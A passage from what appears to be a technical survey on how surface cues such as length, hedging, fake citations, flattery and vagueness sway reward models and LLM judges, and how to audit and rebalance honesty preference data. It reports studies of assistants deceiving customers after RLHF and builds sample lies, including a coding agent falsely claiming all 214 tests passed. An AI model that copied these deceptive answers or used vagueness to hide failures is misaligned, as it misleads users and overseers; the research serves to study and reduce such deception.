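| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 93% | 91% |

Gemma's judgments were about as accurate as chance when the wrong answer had citations. The citation and tone pairs both used questions from a test of common misconceptions, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the gap between those two columns. The formatting pairs used mathematics problems, which a judge can check by working out the answer.

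Gaps in the judges' knowledge may explain some of the errors, but they can't explain all of them, because adding a warning about false authority to the judge's instructions raised the three scores in the first column to 91%, 83% and 75%. Without that warning, a developer who used one of these judges to label honest answers could end up with invented sources in the answers marked as preferred.

### How to isolate a single cue

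Yin and colleagues changed both answers at once, which makes the test hard but doesn't measure the effect of a single cue. Having a language model rewrite an answer, for example to make it longer, and comparing the scores before and after doesn't isolate that effect either, because the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever the instruction.

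Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) solved this in *RATE* by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite reversed the change made in the first, and they compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

Suppose an answer with typing errors scores 2.0, and that extra length adds 0.3 points and clean spelling adds 0.5. A rewriter lengthens the answer and also corrects the errors, which raises the score to 2.8. If we compared this rewrite with the original, we would attribute all 0.8 points to length. The rewriter then shortens the longer version but keeps the clean spelling, so the second rewrite scores 2.5. The 0.3-point difference between the two rewrites is the effect of length alone.

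The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and only add to or subtract from the score. If the rewriter drops a fact whenever it shortens an answer, the loss will look like an effect of length. This matters for honesty because the missing fact could be what a deceptive answer would leave out.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to study five cues in four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data. They made about 100 pairs for each cue, and three people judged each pair. They then calculated two rates:

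$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the cue in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the same for the majority vote of the three people. Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the cue. Miscalibration is how often the model's preference differs from the majority's. A model can match people on skew and still differ from them on every pair, if both prefer more of the cue in half of the pairs but never in the same ones.

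| Cue | What the rewrite adds | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | 60% | 34% |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | 90% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 48% | 21% |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims with little detail | 61% | Much less often |

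Across the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was only 12.6% for structure, so people mostly share the preference behind the 90% in the table. For jargon and vagueness it was over 50%, so the reward models predicted people's choices less accurately than random guessing would have.

Both rates are necessary because the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version much more often, roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

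Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated how much more of a cue one of the two versions contained with which version was chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who on the whole slightly disliked these cues, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favor them.

Jargon may be an example of how this happens. In the reward models' training data, people had slightly favoured answers with jargon. But when the rewrites changed only the jargon, people chose the version with jargon just 21% of the time. A likely explanation is that jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to score jargon itself more highly.

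These answers contained no deliberate lies either. The percentages are rough because there were about 100 pairs per cue. The vagueness result needs particular care because the three human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about. They did the judging because the questions required expertise in language technology. In the one example they print, the vague answer is also a series of headed points, so the reward models may have rewarded the format as well as the vagueness.

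### Why vagueness can pass for honesty

In the earlier example, a coding agent saw two of 214 tests fail and told the user that all had passed. Anyone who opened the log would discover the lie. Suppose the agent had instead written, "I ran the full suite after the change, and the results look good overall." This hides the failures just as well, but it is hard to call false, since 99% of the tests did pass. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may have come to favour vague answers because raters can't easily find errors in them and so penalize them less.

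A model can become more accurate by giving vaguer answers, without learning anything new. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked models when famous people were born and died. A small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, was right 13.8% of the time. When the researchers reduced its dates to the century, its accuracy rose to 87.1%.

To stop a model from winning this way, Ellinger and Groh also score how much an answer says. A wrong answer loses one point, a refusal gets zero, and a correct date earns

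$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

where $w$ is the length in years of the period that the answer leaves open. The formula treats a range of a thousand years as no information and an exact day as full information. On this scale, the small model's average went from −0.74 to only 0.03 when its answers became centuries.

A model may know the year of Einstein's birth without being sure of the day. Suppose it has a 20% chance of getting the full date right, a 90% chance of getting the year right, and no doubt about the century:

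| Answer | Chance of being right | Points if right | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 20% | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 1879 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| The nineteenth century | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A judge who penalizes only false statements would prefer the century, but the scoring rule gives the year a higher score. The year is also the most honest answer here, because it gives the user all the information the model has and no more.

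Ellinger and Groh trained models to answer this way. For each question about dates and places, they sampled 20 answers and found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. The model then learned to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. For Ministral 3 3B, this produced slightly less accurate dates than cutting every answer down to the year (69.5% against 74.5%), but the average score was about twice as high (0.30 against 0.15). The largest of their four models, Gemma 4 31B, scored higher when the researchers instead applied one level of precision to all its answers.

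After training, all four models were also more likely to become vaguer on other kinds of questions when their original confidence was low. The effect ranged from slight to very strong. This vagueness is informative, as a hedge is when it follows the model's uncertainty.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off between precision and accuracy. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) improved factual accuracy on two sets of questions by rewriting uncertain claims to be less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) does something similar for claims in longer answers, but warns that the technique could make weak systems look trustworthy just because their answers are vague. Measuring accuracy alone can't reveal this, so a test also has to measure how much information the answers contain.

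### What each cue can be checked against

These cues differ in what a developer could compare them with to find out whether an answer is honest:

| Cue | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Citations and specific details | The source or the facts |
| Vagueness | What the model knows but left out |
| Confident or hesitant tone | How sure the model is |
| Agreement with the user | What the model says when the user gives no opinion |
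| Length, lists, jargon, praise and apologies | Nothing |

The cues in the last row are not evidence of honesty by themselves. An honest answer may need more words to mention a failure, but the mention makes it honest, and a deceptive answer can be just as long while leaving the failure out.

Citations are the easiest of these cues to check, and a reward can include the check. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system trained to write research reports, has a reward that looks up each citation in a store of retrieved text. Part of the reward is the share of cited sources that exist in the store. For another part, a language model compares each claim with the text cited for it and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. Adding fake sources would lower such a reward, but it would raise the score from a judge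 that only counts citations.

But an assistant can still deceive with true claims and real sources. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says an investment fund has historically "demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out the high risks. This is called paltering, and detecting it requires knowing what the assistant knew, not just checking the stated facts.

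Liang and colleagues tested an assistant based on Llama 3 8B in a simulated shop. When its information showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the feature was present in 12% of cases before RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and in 68% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs separately with multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had mostly stopped committing itself to reporting the truth, without becoming much more confused about it.

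These were small models by 2026 standards, and their training rewarded customer satisfaction, not honesty. The measure also needs a definite claim to compare with the belief, so it doesn't work when an assistant says only "many customers love this phone."

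## How can cues be found in a dataset before training?

Surface cues are in the text of the answers, so a developer can look for them before training the language model. This audit needs only the answer pairs and their labels. It begins with simple counts and ends with a small classifier trained to pick out the honest answers by their wording.

### Comparing the two sides

The developer records each answer's length, hedges, apologies, negations, list formatting and any other feature that might differ between the chosen and rejected answers. The developer can then compare each feature's average in the two groups and calculate the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has more of it.

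The average difference in a feature and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has more of it can each mislead on their own. Suppose the chosen answer has one fewer hedge than the rejected answer in nine of ten pairs and 20 more in the tenth. The chosen answers then average 1.1 more hedges, even though they have more hedges in only 10% of pairs. For a yes-or-no feature such as list formatting, only the pairs in which exactly one answer has it are informative, because a list in both answers can't explain the choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted lists this way.

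*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the October 2026 study of reward models that learn to prefer harmful answers, includes a balance table of this kind. "Chosen" means the harmful answer in its medical, financial and test pairs, and the politer of two sound answers in its control pairs. The last column here is average hedges divided by average length.

| Pairs | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Hedges, chosen / rejected | Hedges per 100 tokens |
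|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training (1,000) | 221.4 / 235.1 | 5.76 / 5.85 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Financial training (1,000) | 201.8 / 222.7 | 4.40 / 4.53 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
| Politeness control (1,000) | 138.5 / 107.2 | 6.05 / 4.43 | 4.4 / 4.1 |
| Test (799) | 174.3 / 178.9 | 3.40 / 2.63 | 2.0 / 1.5 |

In the medical pairs, the chosen answers are only 6% shorter than the rejected ones and have 2% fewer hedges, so neither length nor hedging predicts the label well. The researchers kept the differences small by setting the length and amount of hedging for each batch of answers independently of the label.

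In the control pairs, the chosen answers are 29% longer and contain 37% more hedges, as mentioned earlier. (The study's table gives these gaps as 22.6% and 26.8% because it divides by the larger side.) But they have only about 6% more hedges per token, so most of the extra hedges come with the extra length. In the test pairs, the lengths are almost equal, but the harmful answers contain 29% more hedges. An audit that reported only hedge counts would make the two datasets look alike, even though the control pairs differ mainly in length and the test pairs in hedging.

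It also helps to read some of the pairs. In the example that the study prints from its control set, the rejected answer has more words like "might", "generally" and "usually", which is the opposite of the average pattern. When the researchers read the control pairs, they also noticed that the politer answers tended to be less specific, which neither column of counts would have shown. For example, one chosen reply about afternoon headaches leaves out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the rejected reply mentions.

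Equal averages don't rule out a cue either, as the earlier example with blatant and subtle lies showed. Comparing the averages separately for each type of lie would have exposed that cue.

### Training a classifier on the answers alone

Several weak cues can add up to a strong one, and a table of averages doesn't show how strong they are together. An answer-only classifier does. It has to tell honest or true answers from the others without seeing the question. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the counts:

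$$P(\text{honest}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_f \beta_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $z_f$ is the value of feature $f$, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $\beta_f$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. A classifier given only an answer's word count and number of hedges can't check the answer's claims. If it does better than chance on new pairs, the two sides differ in form.

The developer splits the data into five parts, or folds, trains the classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has served as the test. Both answers in a pair must be in the same fold. They share a topic and usually many words, so a classifier trained on one has already seen much of the other. Splitting a pair can lower the score instead of inflating it. A classifier that had learned from one answer to associate "watermelon" with honesty would give the other watermelon answer the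 same label, which would always be wrong because the two answers in a pair have opposite labels.

Luck can also push a score above or below chance. To measure this effect, the developer can swap each pair's labels with 50% probability, rerun the whole audit, and repeat both steps many times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much the score varies when the wording contains no information about the labels.

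For preference pairs, a sensible input to the classifier is the difference between the two answers' features. Its formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward based only on surface features (the constant drops out if the order of the answers is random). The classifier's accuracy on new pairs directly estimates the share of labels a reward model could get right from those features without learning anything about honesty.

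The last step is to drop one feature at a time and retrain. A large fall in the score means the dropped feature contributed something the others couldn't replace.

### What happened to TruthfulQA

The best-known use of such audits is on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. One version of the test gave each question one correct answer and several wrong ones.

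In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how to score well on this version without reading the questions. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, and two options that mean the same thing can't both be the only correct one, so both can be ruled out. The correct option was also often the odd one out. Turner and Kurzeja combined the two tricks in a small decision tree, which used whichever trick left fewer options and guessed among those. From their own labels for 256 questions, they estimated that the tree would be right 79.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing, although they later said the 79.6% might be slightly too high. A language model that applied the tricks without seeing the questions got about two thirds right.

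The TruthfulQA team responded with a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, which makes both tricks useless. They picked each incorrect answer by hand and tried to match it to the correct one in format and length.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited the new version, which has 790 pairs. The classifier used six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, hedges per word, number of words, average word length, and the share of words that are distinct. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly and separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers swapped labels at random within the pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 (standard deviation 0.017), and none of the 10,000 repetitions reached 0.715.

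The attempt to match lengths largely succeeded, since true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6. But true answers contain more negations, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.15 for false ones. A negation opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

| Features dropped | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Number of negations | 62.5% | 0.641 |
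| Average word length | 68.8% | 0.690 |
| Hedges per word | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 68.4% | 0.709 |
| Opening negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |
| Share of distinct words | 68.9% | 0.718 |
| Both negation features | 58.2% | 0.592 |

Dropping features one at a time can hide a predictive feature if it overlaps with another. Opening negation alone would give an AUC of about 0.6, by the formula used earlier for hedge rates. Yet dropping it changes almost nothing in the table, because the number of negations contains nearly the same information. When Namjoo and colleagues dropped both features together, the AUC fell by 0.12, so related features should be dropped as a group as well as one by one.

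Hedging contributes little to this result, but we can infer almost nothing from that about hedging in preference pairs, because TruthfulQA's answers contain few hedges. Its true answers have roughly one per 200 words, and its false answers one per 500.

### Other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on thirteen other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, which pairs 10,000 correct answers with invented ones. The audit's six features separated the two with an AUC of 0.973, mainly because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the features related to length and regularity, the AUC dropped to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA, and the six features were almost as effective on those (AUC 0.971).

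MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations, had an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone gave 0.710, so the answers must differ in other ways too. MedHallu takes its correct answers from the conclusions of published research and its false ones from a language model. This difference in source is one of the ways cues get into preference pairs.

At the low end, the AUC was 0.509 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 0.500 for RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE result is weak evidence of balance because that audit used only 277 texts. The AUC with shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 0.046, so the audit could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.55.

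Accuracy can be misleading when the two labels aren't equally common. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the classifier had an accuracy of 75% but an AUC of only 0.542. Three quarters of the options are wrong, so a classifier that called every option wrong would also be 75% accurate.

### From benchmarks to training pairs

These datasets are for testing models, and their false answers are usually mistakes rather than lies. The same method works on contrast pairs, because it needs only two answers and a label, but the numbers from these datasets don't transfer. TruthfulQA's answers are about nine words long, while the answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues generated for preference training averaged more than 240 tokens, and cues that matter in a single sentence may matter much less in a long report. The direction of a cue can also change, since true answers are slightly longer than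 false ones in TruthfulQA and much shorter in HaluEval QA.

Preference models trained on truthfulness data may make some use of negation. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from features found in a language model's internal activity. For TruthfulQA, the most prominent features included one for "Negation or disagreement" and one for untrue remarks. The feature descriptions are approximate, though, and a model that was really judging truth could also use negation.

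In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited actual preference data. People had watched short videos and chosen the better of two descriptions of the emotions in them, written by two of seven AI systems. The table shows how well several methods predicted people's choices in 1,625 pairs, measured by a score similar to accuracy.

| What the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 56.1 |
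| Which system wrote each one | 65.5 |
| Both | 65.8 |
| The text (a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters) | 66.5 |
| The text, video frames and sound (another fine-tuned 7-billion model) | 66.8 |

Knowing which system wrote each description was about as useful for predicting people's preferences as reading the descriptions and watching the video. Some systems won 79% of their comparisons and others 32%. A simple word-frequency classifier identified the system 99.5% of the time, so a model can also infer it from the text. When people had preferred the description from the system that usually lost, the fine-tuned models still chose the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of cases.

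This shows that trained judges can follow a cue that an audit would find, and it is better evidence of that than any benchmark. But some systems may write better descriptions, which would partly justify favouring them. The pairs are also unrelated to honesty.

An audit can't show by itself that a model will rely on a cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which a classifier can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. The researchers edited the first sentence so that such a classifier would get the label wrong, and models trained on both sentences still got most of these examples right. High accuracy from the second sentence alone is therefore a warning that a model could take the shortcut.

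### When "No" is the right answer

TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so true answers often deny something. For example, the correct reply to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is "No". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation may be appropriate in such answers, but they object that it shouldn't be so informative about whether an answer is true in a general test of truthfulness.

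Even if every negation in TruthfulQA is legitimate, the other four features give an AUC of 0.592, more than six standard deviations above the average with shuffled labels.

For contrast pairs, one way to decide whether a feature is a surface cue is to ask whether it would still mark the honest answer if the facts were different. If the coding agent's tests had all passed, the honest reply would begin with "Yes", with no apology. The "No" and the apology follow from the bad news, so they predict honesty only because the dataset contains so much bad news. The honest reply would agree with the test log whether the tests passed or failed. A classifier can't make this distinction, so someone has to judge each predictive feature.

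### Style or knowledge?

A bigger classifier can find subtler cues than those on a list of six, but its success is harder to interpret. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA.

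That doesn't mean that style gives away 83% of the answers. Anyone who reads "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" next to "You grow watermelons in your stomach" can tell which is true without the question, and so can a language model. The 14-point gap between this result and the six-feature classifier could come from knowledge, from cues that aren't on the list, or from both. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen saw both answers together and the six-feature classifier labelled them one at a time.)

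Comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning can help reveal cues. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B was given only the options and scored 23% before fine-tuning and 41% after. The 18-point gain from training on the options suggests that the model learned patterns specific to the dataset, but it may also have become better at using what it already knew.

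Contrast pairs built like DolusChat largely avoid this ambiguity. For example, whether a robot coach taught a dancer outdated choreography is an invented fact that appears only in the prompt, so a model can't know it from general knowledge. If a large model can pick out the truthful answer without the prompt, it must be using something about the answers themselves, such as their tone, the amount of bad news or an implausible lie. For such data, a fine-tuned answer-only model is the most sensitive test, and its results are fairly unambiguous.

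A sensitive test is also worth running on cleaned data. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a short description. Other researchers produced a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which models prompted without the description did worse. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The cleaning made the shortcut harder for a prompted model to use but did not remove it.

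### Cues that nobody listed

Word lists miss some examples of the cues they are meant to cover. The hedges that Namjoo and colleagues list include "may" and "probably" but not "I think" or "I believe", and their negations include "didn't" but not "haven't". They added 13 more negative words, such as "without" and "hardly", but this made almost no difference on TruthfulQA. The gaps might matter more on other data. In the honest answer about the test suite, their lists would miss "I think" and "haven't".

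A more serious gap is that an audit can miss a type of cue that nobody considered. In the emotion descriptions, an audit of length and hedging would have found only a weak pattern and missed that the writer's identity was a cue. Matching lengths wouldn't have helped much, since knowing the writer still gave a score of 63.6 on the 310 pairs with similar lengths.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find features without listing them first:

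1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to describe each pair with a few features, on average four out of a possible 32.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words.
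4. Check the description on 300 other pairs, and discard the feature if the description doesn't fit them.
5. Measure how well each remaining feature predicts the label when the difference in length is held constant.

They applied this to seven preference datasets. Several of the features they found bear on honesty:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning | Share of pairs |
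|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Presents things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 points | 10% |

A developer who mixed honesty pairs with these datasets would add many examples that favour confident and optimistic answers. The table shows correlations, so the raters may not have cared about these features themselves, but a model can still learn them.

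Their method also misses a good part of what a model can learn from the pairs. The 32 features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. None of the seven datasets consists of contrast pairs of honest and deceptive answers. In such a dataset, one of the features should be honesty itself, perhaps under a description such as "admits a mistake", and a person would have to recognize it and avoid treating it as a surface cue.

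Some cues are visible only when the answer is read with its prompt. Suppose half of the users ask "Did the tests pass?" and half ask "Did any tests fail?" All the answers are one word long, and every honest answer reports a failure. The honest answer is then "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second, so a classifier that sees only the answers can do no better than chance. A model that also reads the question can get every pair right by always reporting a failure, without looking at the test results.

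Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found a milder case in SNLI, a widely used dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. When they added the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a person, accuracy rose to 74.6%. With the extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed free of shortcuts. It is easy to run the same check on contrast pairs by giving the classifier the first word of the question or the topic of the scenario along with the answer, and seeing whether its score goes up.

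## How can cues be balanced out, and what does each method cost?

Developers can weaken the link between a cue and the honest label in five ways. They can write both answers in each pair to match on the cue, discard the pairs that most favour the cue, add pairs in which the cue loses, add ties, or edit a reward model after training. The experiments described here tested these methods on cues such as length, negation and emojis. None trained a model on honest and deceptive answers, so the methods' value for honesty training is inferred.

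### New answers to the test-suite question

In the earlier example, a coding agent saw two of 214 tests fail. Its honest answer was long, hedged and apologetic, and the lie was 11 confident words. An honest answer can be just as short and confident:

> No, two of the 214 tests failed. Hold off on merging.

This also has 11 words in two sentences. A lie can have the style of the original honest answer:

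> Yes, as far as I can tell. I ran the full suite after the change, and I think all 214 tests passed, including the ones in the payments module. I'm sorry it took a while, and I should probably have run it sooner. I haven't looked at every line of the output, so it's possible I missed a warning, but I didn't see any failures. The full log is in test-output.txt. I'd probably still have someone look at it before merging.

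This lie has 81 words, five hedges and an apology. Finally, here is an answer with the same facts and advice as the short honest one, but in a different tone:

> I'm sorry, but no. I ran the whole suite, and two of the 214 tests failed, so I'd hold off on merging for now.

The first section compared two reward models, one that gives three points for agreement with what the agent knows and one that gives three points for an apology. The original pair couldn't separate them. Each of the new pairs can:

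| Pair | Loss, honesty model | Loss, apology model |
|---|---|---|
| Original: long honest answer beats short lie | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Matched: short honest answer beats short lie | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Reversed: short honest answer beats long lie | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Tie: short honest answer against apologetic honest answer, random label | 0.69 | 1.55 on average |

The honest answer is still bad news in every pair. To balance this cue too, the dataset would need scenarios in which the tests passed and the lie is the bad news, such as one where an agent invents a failure to avoid its next task.

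### Matched writing

The most direct method is to fix the style of both answers before writing them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the study of reward models that learn to prefer harmful advice, set length and hedging for each batch regardless of the label. A model wrote the questions and the harmful answers first, then the sound answers in a separate pass. A model that writes both at once may make their styles contrast. DolusChat runs that risk because its truthful and deceptive answers come from a single prompt.

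The researchers also controlled three features that a word count would miss:

- The user never states a belief or a plan, so agreeing with the user can't predict the label.
- Half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and half talk the user out of something necessary, so urging action can't predict it either.
- The sound answers must not read as corrections or send the user to a doctor when a direct answer is safe.

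An honesty dataset could use similar rules, with as many invented failures as hidden ones.

This left only small gaps in the medical training pairs, as the earlier audit table showed, but it doesn't guarantee balance. A different model wrote the test pairs, which were much less balanced in hedging, so auditing the finished pairs is worthwhile even if the instructions were balanced.

Both answers in a pair can be given the same style, or each can be given a style at random. If both have the same number of apologies, the difference is zero, so the update formula from the two-feature example leaves the weight on apologies unchanged. A model that already favours apologies will keep favouring them. This is the case for the apology model in the table, which has a loss of 0.69 on the matched pair but gets no update to that weight. If each answer gets its own random style, the honest one will sometimes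 have more apologies and sometimes fewer. Pairs that contradict the model's existing preference then get more weight in training, and the preference shrinks. Separate draws therefore seem safer for a model that starts out with preferences about style, as reward models do.

Matched writing is also somewhat less realistic, and matching the number of hedges can make it less honest. If the plan calls for two hedges and the agent is sure of everything it reports, the writer must express doubts that the agent doesn't have.

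### Pruning

A developer who already has a dataset can delete the pairs that do most to make the cue predictive. Namjoo and colleagues automated this in a procedure called Audit-Prune, which uses the six-feature classifier from their audit of TruthfulQA. It gives pair $i$ the score

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot \overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$. The term $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference in that feature between this pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average of that difference across the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average, and 0 otherwise.

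Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher in negations but one standard deviation lower in word count. If the weight on negations is 0.8, the pair scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The difference in length adds nothing to the score because it runs against the general pattern.

The procedure then works as follows:

1. Delete the pair with the highest score.
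2. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs and recompute all the scores.
3. Repeat until the classifier's AUC on held-out folds falls to a chosen threshold.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.53, deleting pairs and refitting after each deletion left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and reduced the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. When Namjoo and colleagues instead ranked the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

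They compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older method that deletes whichever pairs are easiest to classify from embeddings. With the same number of pairs left, AFLite's AUC was 0.603. That comparison favours Audit-Prune, because the measure uses the same six features that Audit-Prune removes. AFLite's more serious drawback for honesty data is that it may delete a pair because the lie is obvious, since embeddings contain meaning as well as style.

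To find out whether pruning changes what a classifier learns, Namjoo and colleagues built a cue-reversed test of 131 questions, on which guessing would score 50%. A language model wrote false answers with the negations, hedges and extra length typical of true ones, and true answers as bare positive statements. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the output of each of nine language and embedding models, leaving the models themselves unchanged. They trained these classifiers on all of TruthfulQA, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on the cleaned set of 476.

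| Classifier built on | All 790 pairs | 476 random pairs | 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Average of all nine | 48.6% | 42.9% | 58.5% |

The five classifiers listed individually improved significantly when cleaned data replaced the full dataset. Of the other four, three improved slightly and one got slightly worse. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, the nine classifiers averaged 62.9% with the full data and 60.6% with the cleaned data, and none of the nine differences was significant. With random subsets they averaged 61.4%, so most of the loss probably comes from having fewer pairs.

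The cleaning was incomplete. Two of the five still did worse than guessing, and a classifier with only the six surface features got all 131 reversed pairs wrong even after training on cleaned data. Presumably a slight preference for negation or length remained, and the test exaggerated those cues enough to decide every pair. These are simple classifiers on frozen models, so the results don't show that DPO on pruned pairs would work as well.

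Pruning discards most of the data when the cue is strong. If the honest answer is the more hedged one in 90 of 100 pairs, deleting pairs until the two directions are balanced leaves only 20. If every pair follows the pattern of the original test-suite pair, no subset is balanced, and the developer has to write new data.

### Counterfactual augmentation

One option is to write pairs in which the answer with the cue is rejected, like the reversed pair above. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five cues they had measured in reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. In the new pairs, for example, an answer with jargon loses to one without. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and fine-tuned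 the reward models on the mixture.

On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Cue | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
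| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method made the models worse on flattery and structure. They had not been overrating either feature, so training them on more pairs in which the flattering or structured response was rejected made them underrate both.

Any set of pairs in which the cue always loses can overcorrect. Once the cue has no weight, each new pair still rewards the model for giving the cue a negative weight. If a developer added thousands of hedged lies to an honesty dataset and no hedged honest answers, the model could learn to treat hedging as a sign of lying. A measurement like the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues can reveal this, but only for cues that someone has thought to measure.

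### Why ties shrink a cue that nobody has named

A tie is a pair of equally good answers, and a developer adds it to the training data with a random label. This seems a strange thing to do, since half of the labels favour the cue and half oppose it. But the effects don't cancel. If $m$ is the lead that the model gives one of the answers, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$\text{tie loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

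which is lowest at $m = 0$, when the model scores both answers equally.

In the tie between the short honest answer and the apologetic one, the apology model scores the apologetic answer three points higher. If the random label also favors that answer, the model has almost nothing to learn, and the pair's weight in the update is 0.05, but if the label favors the short answer, the weight is 0.95. Over many ties, the updates therefore reduce the apologetic answer's lead. This effect weakens as the lead shrinks and stops when the lead reaches zero, so ties alone don't create the opposite bias, as counterfactual pairs can.

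Training on ties, which are pairs of equally honest answers, can reduce the effect of a cue that nobody has identified. Any difference between the two answers' scores must come from something other than honesty, and training reduces that difference whether it comes from an apology, a contraction or a feature without a name. The cue must differ between the two answers in at least some of the ties. Two cues can also cancel out if, for example, an apology adds a point in every tie and extra length always takes one away, so the ties should include many combinations of cues.

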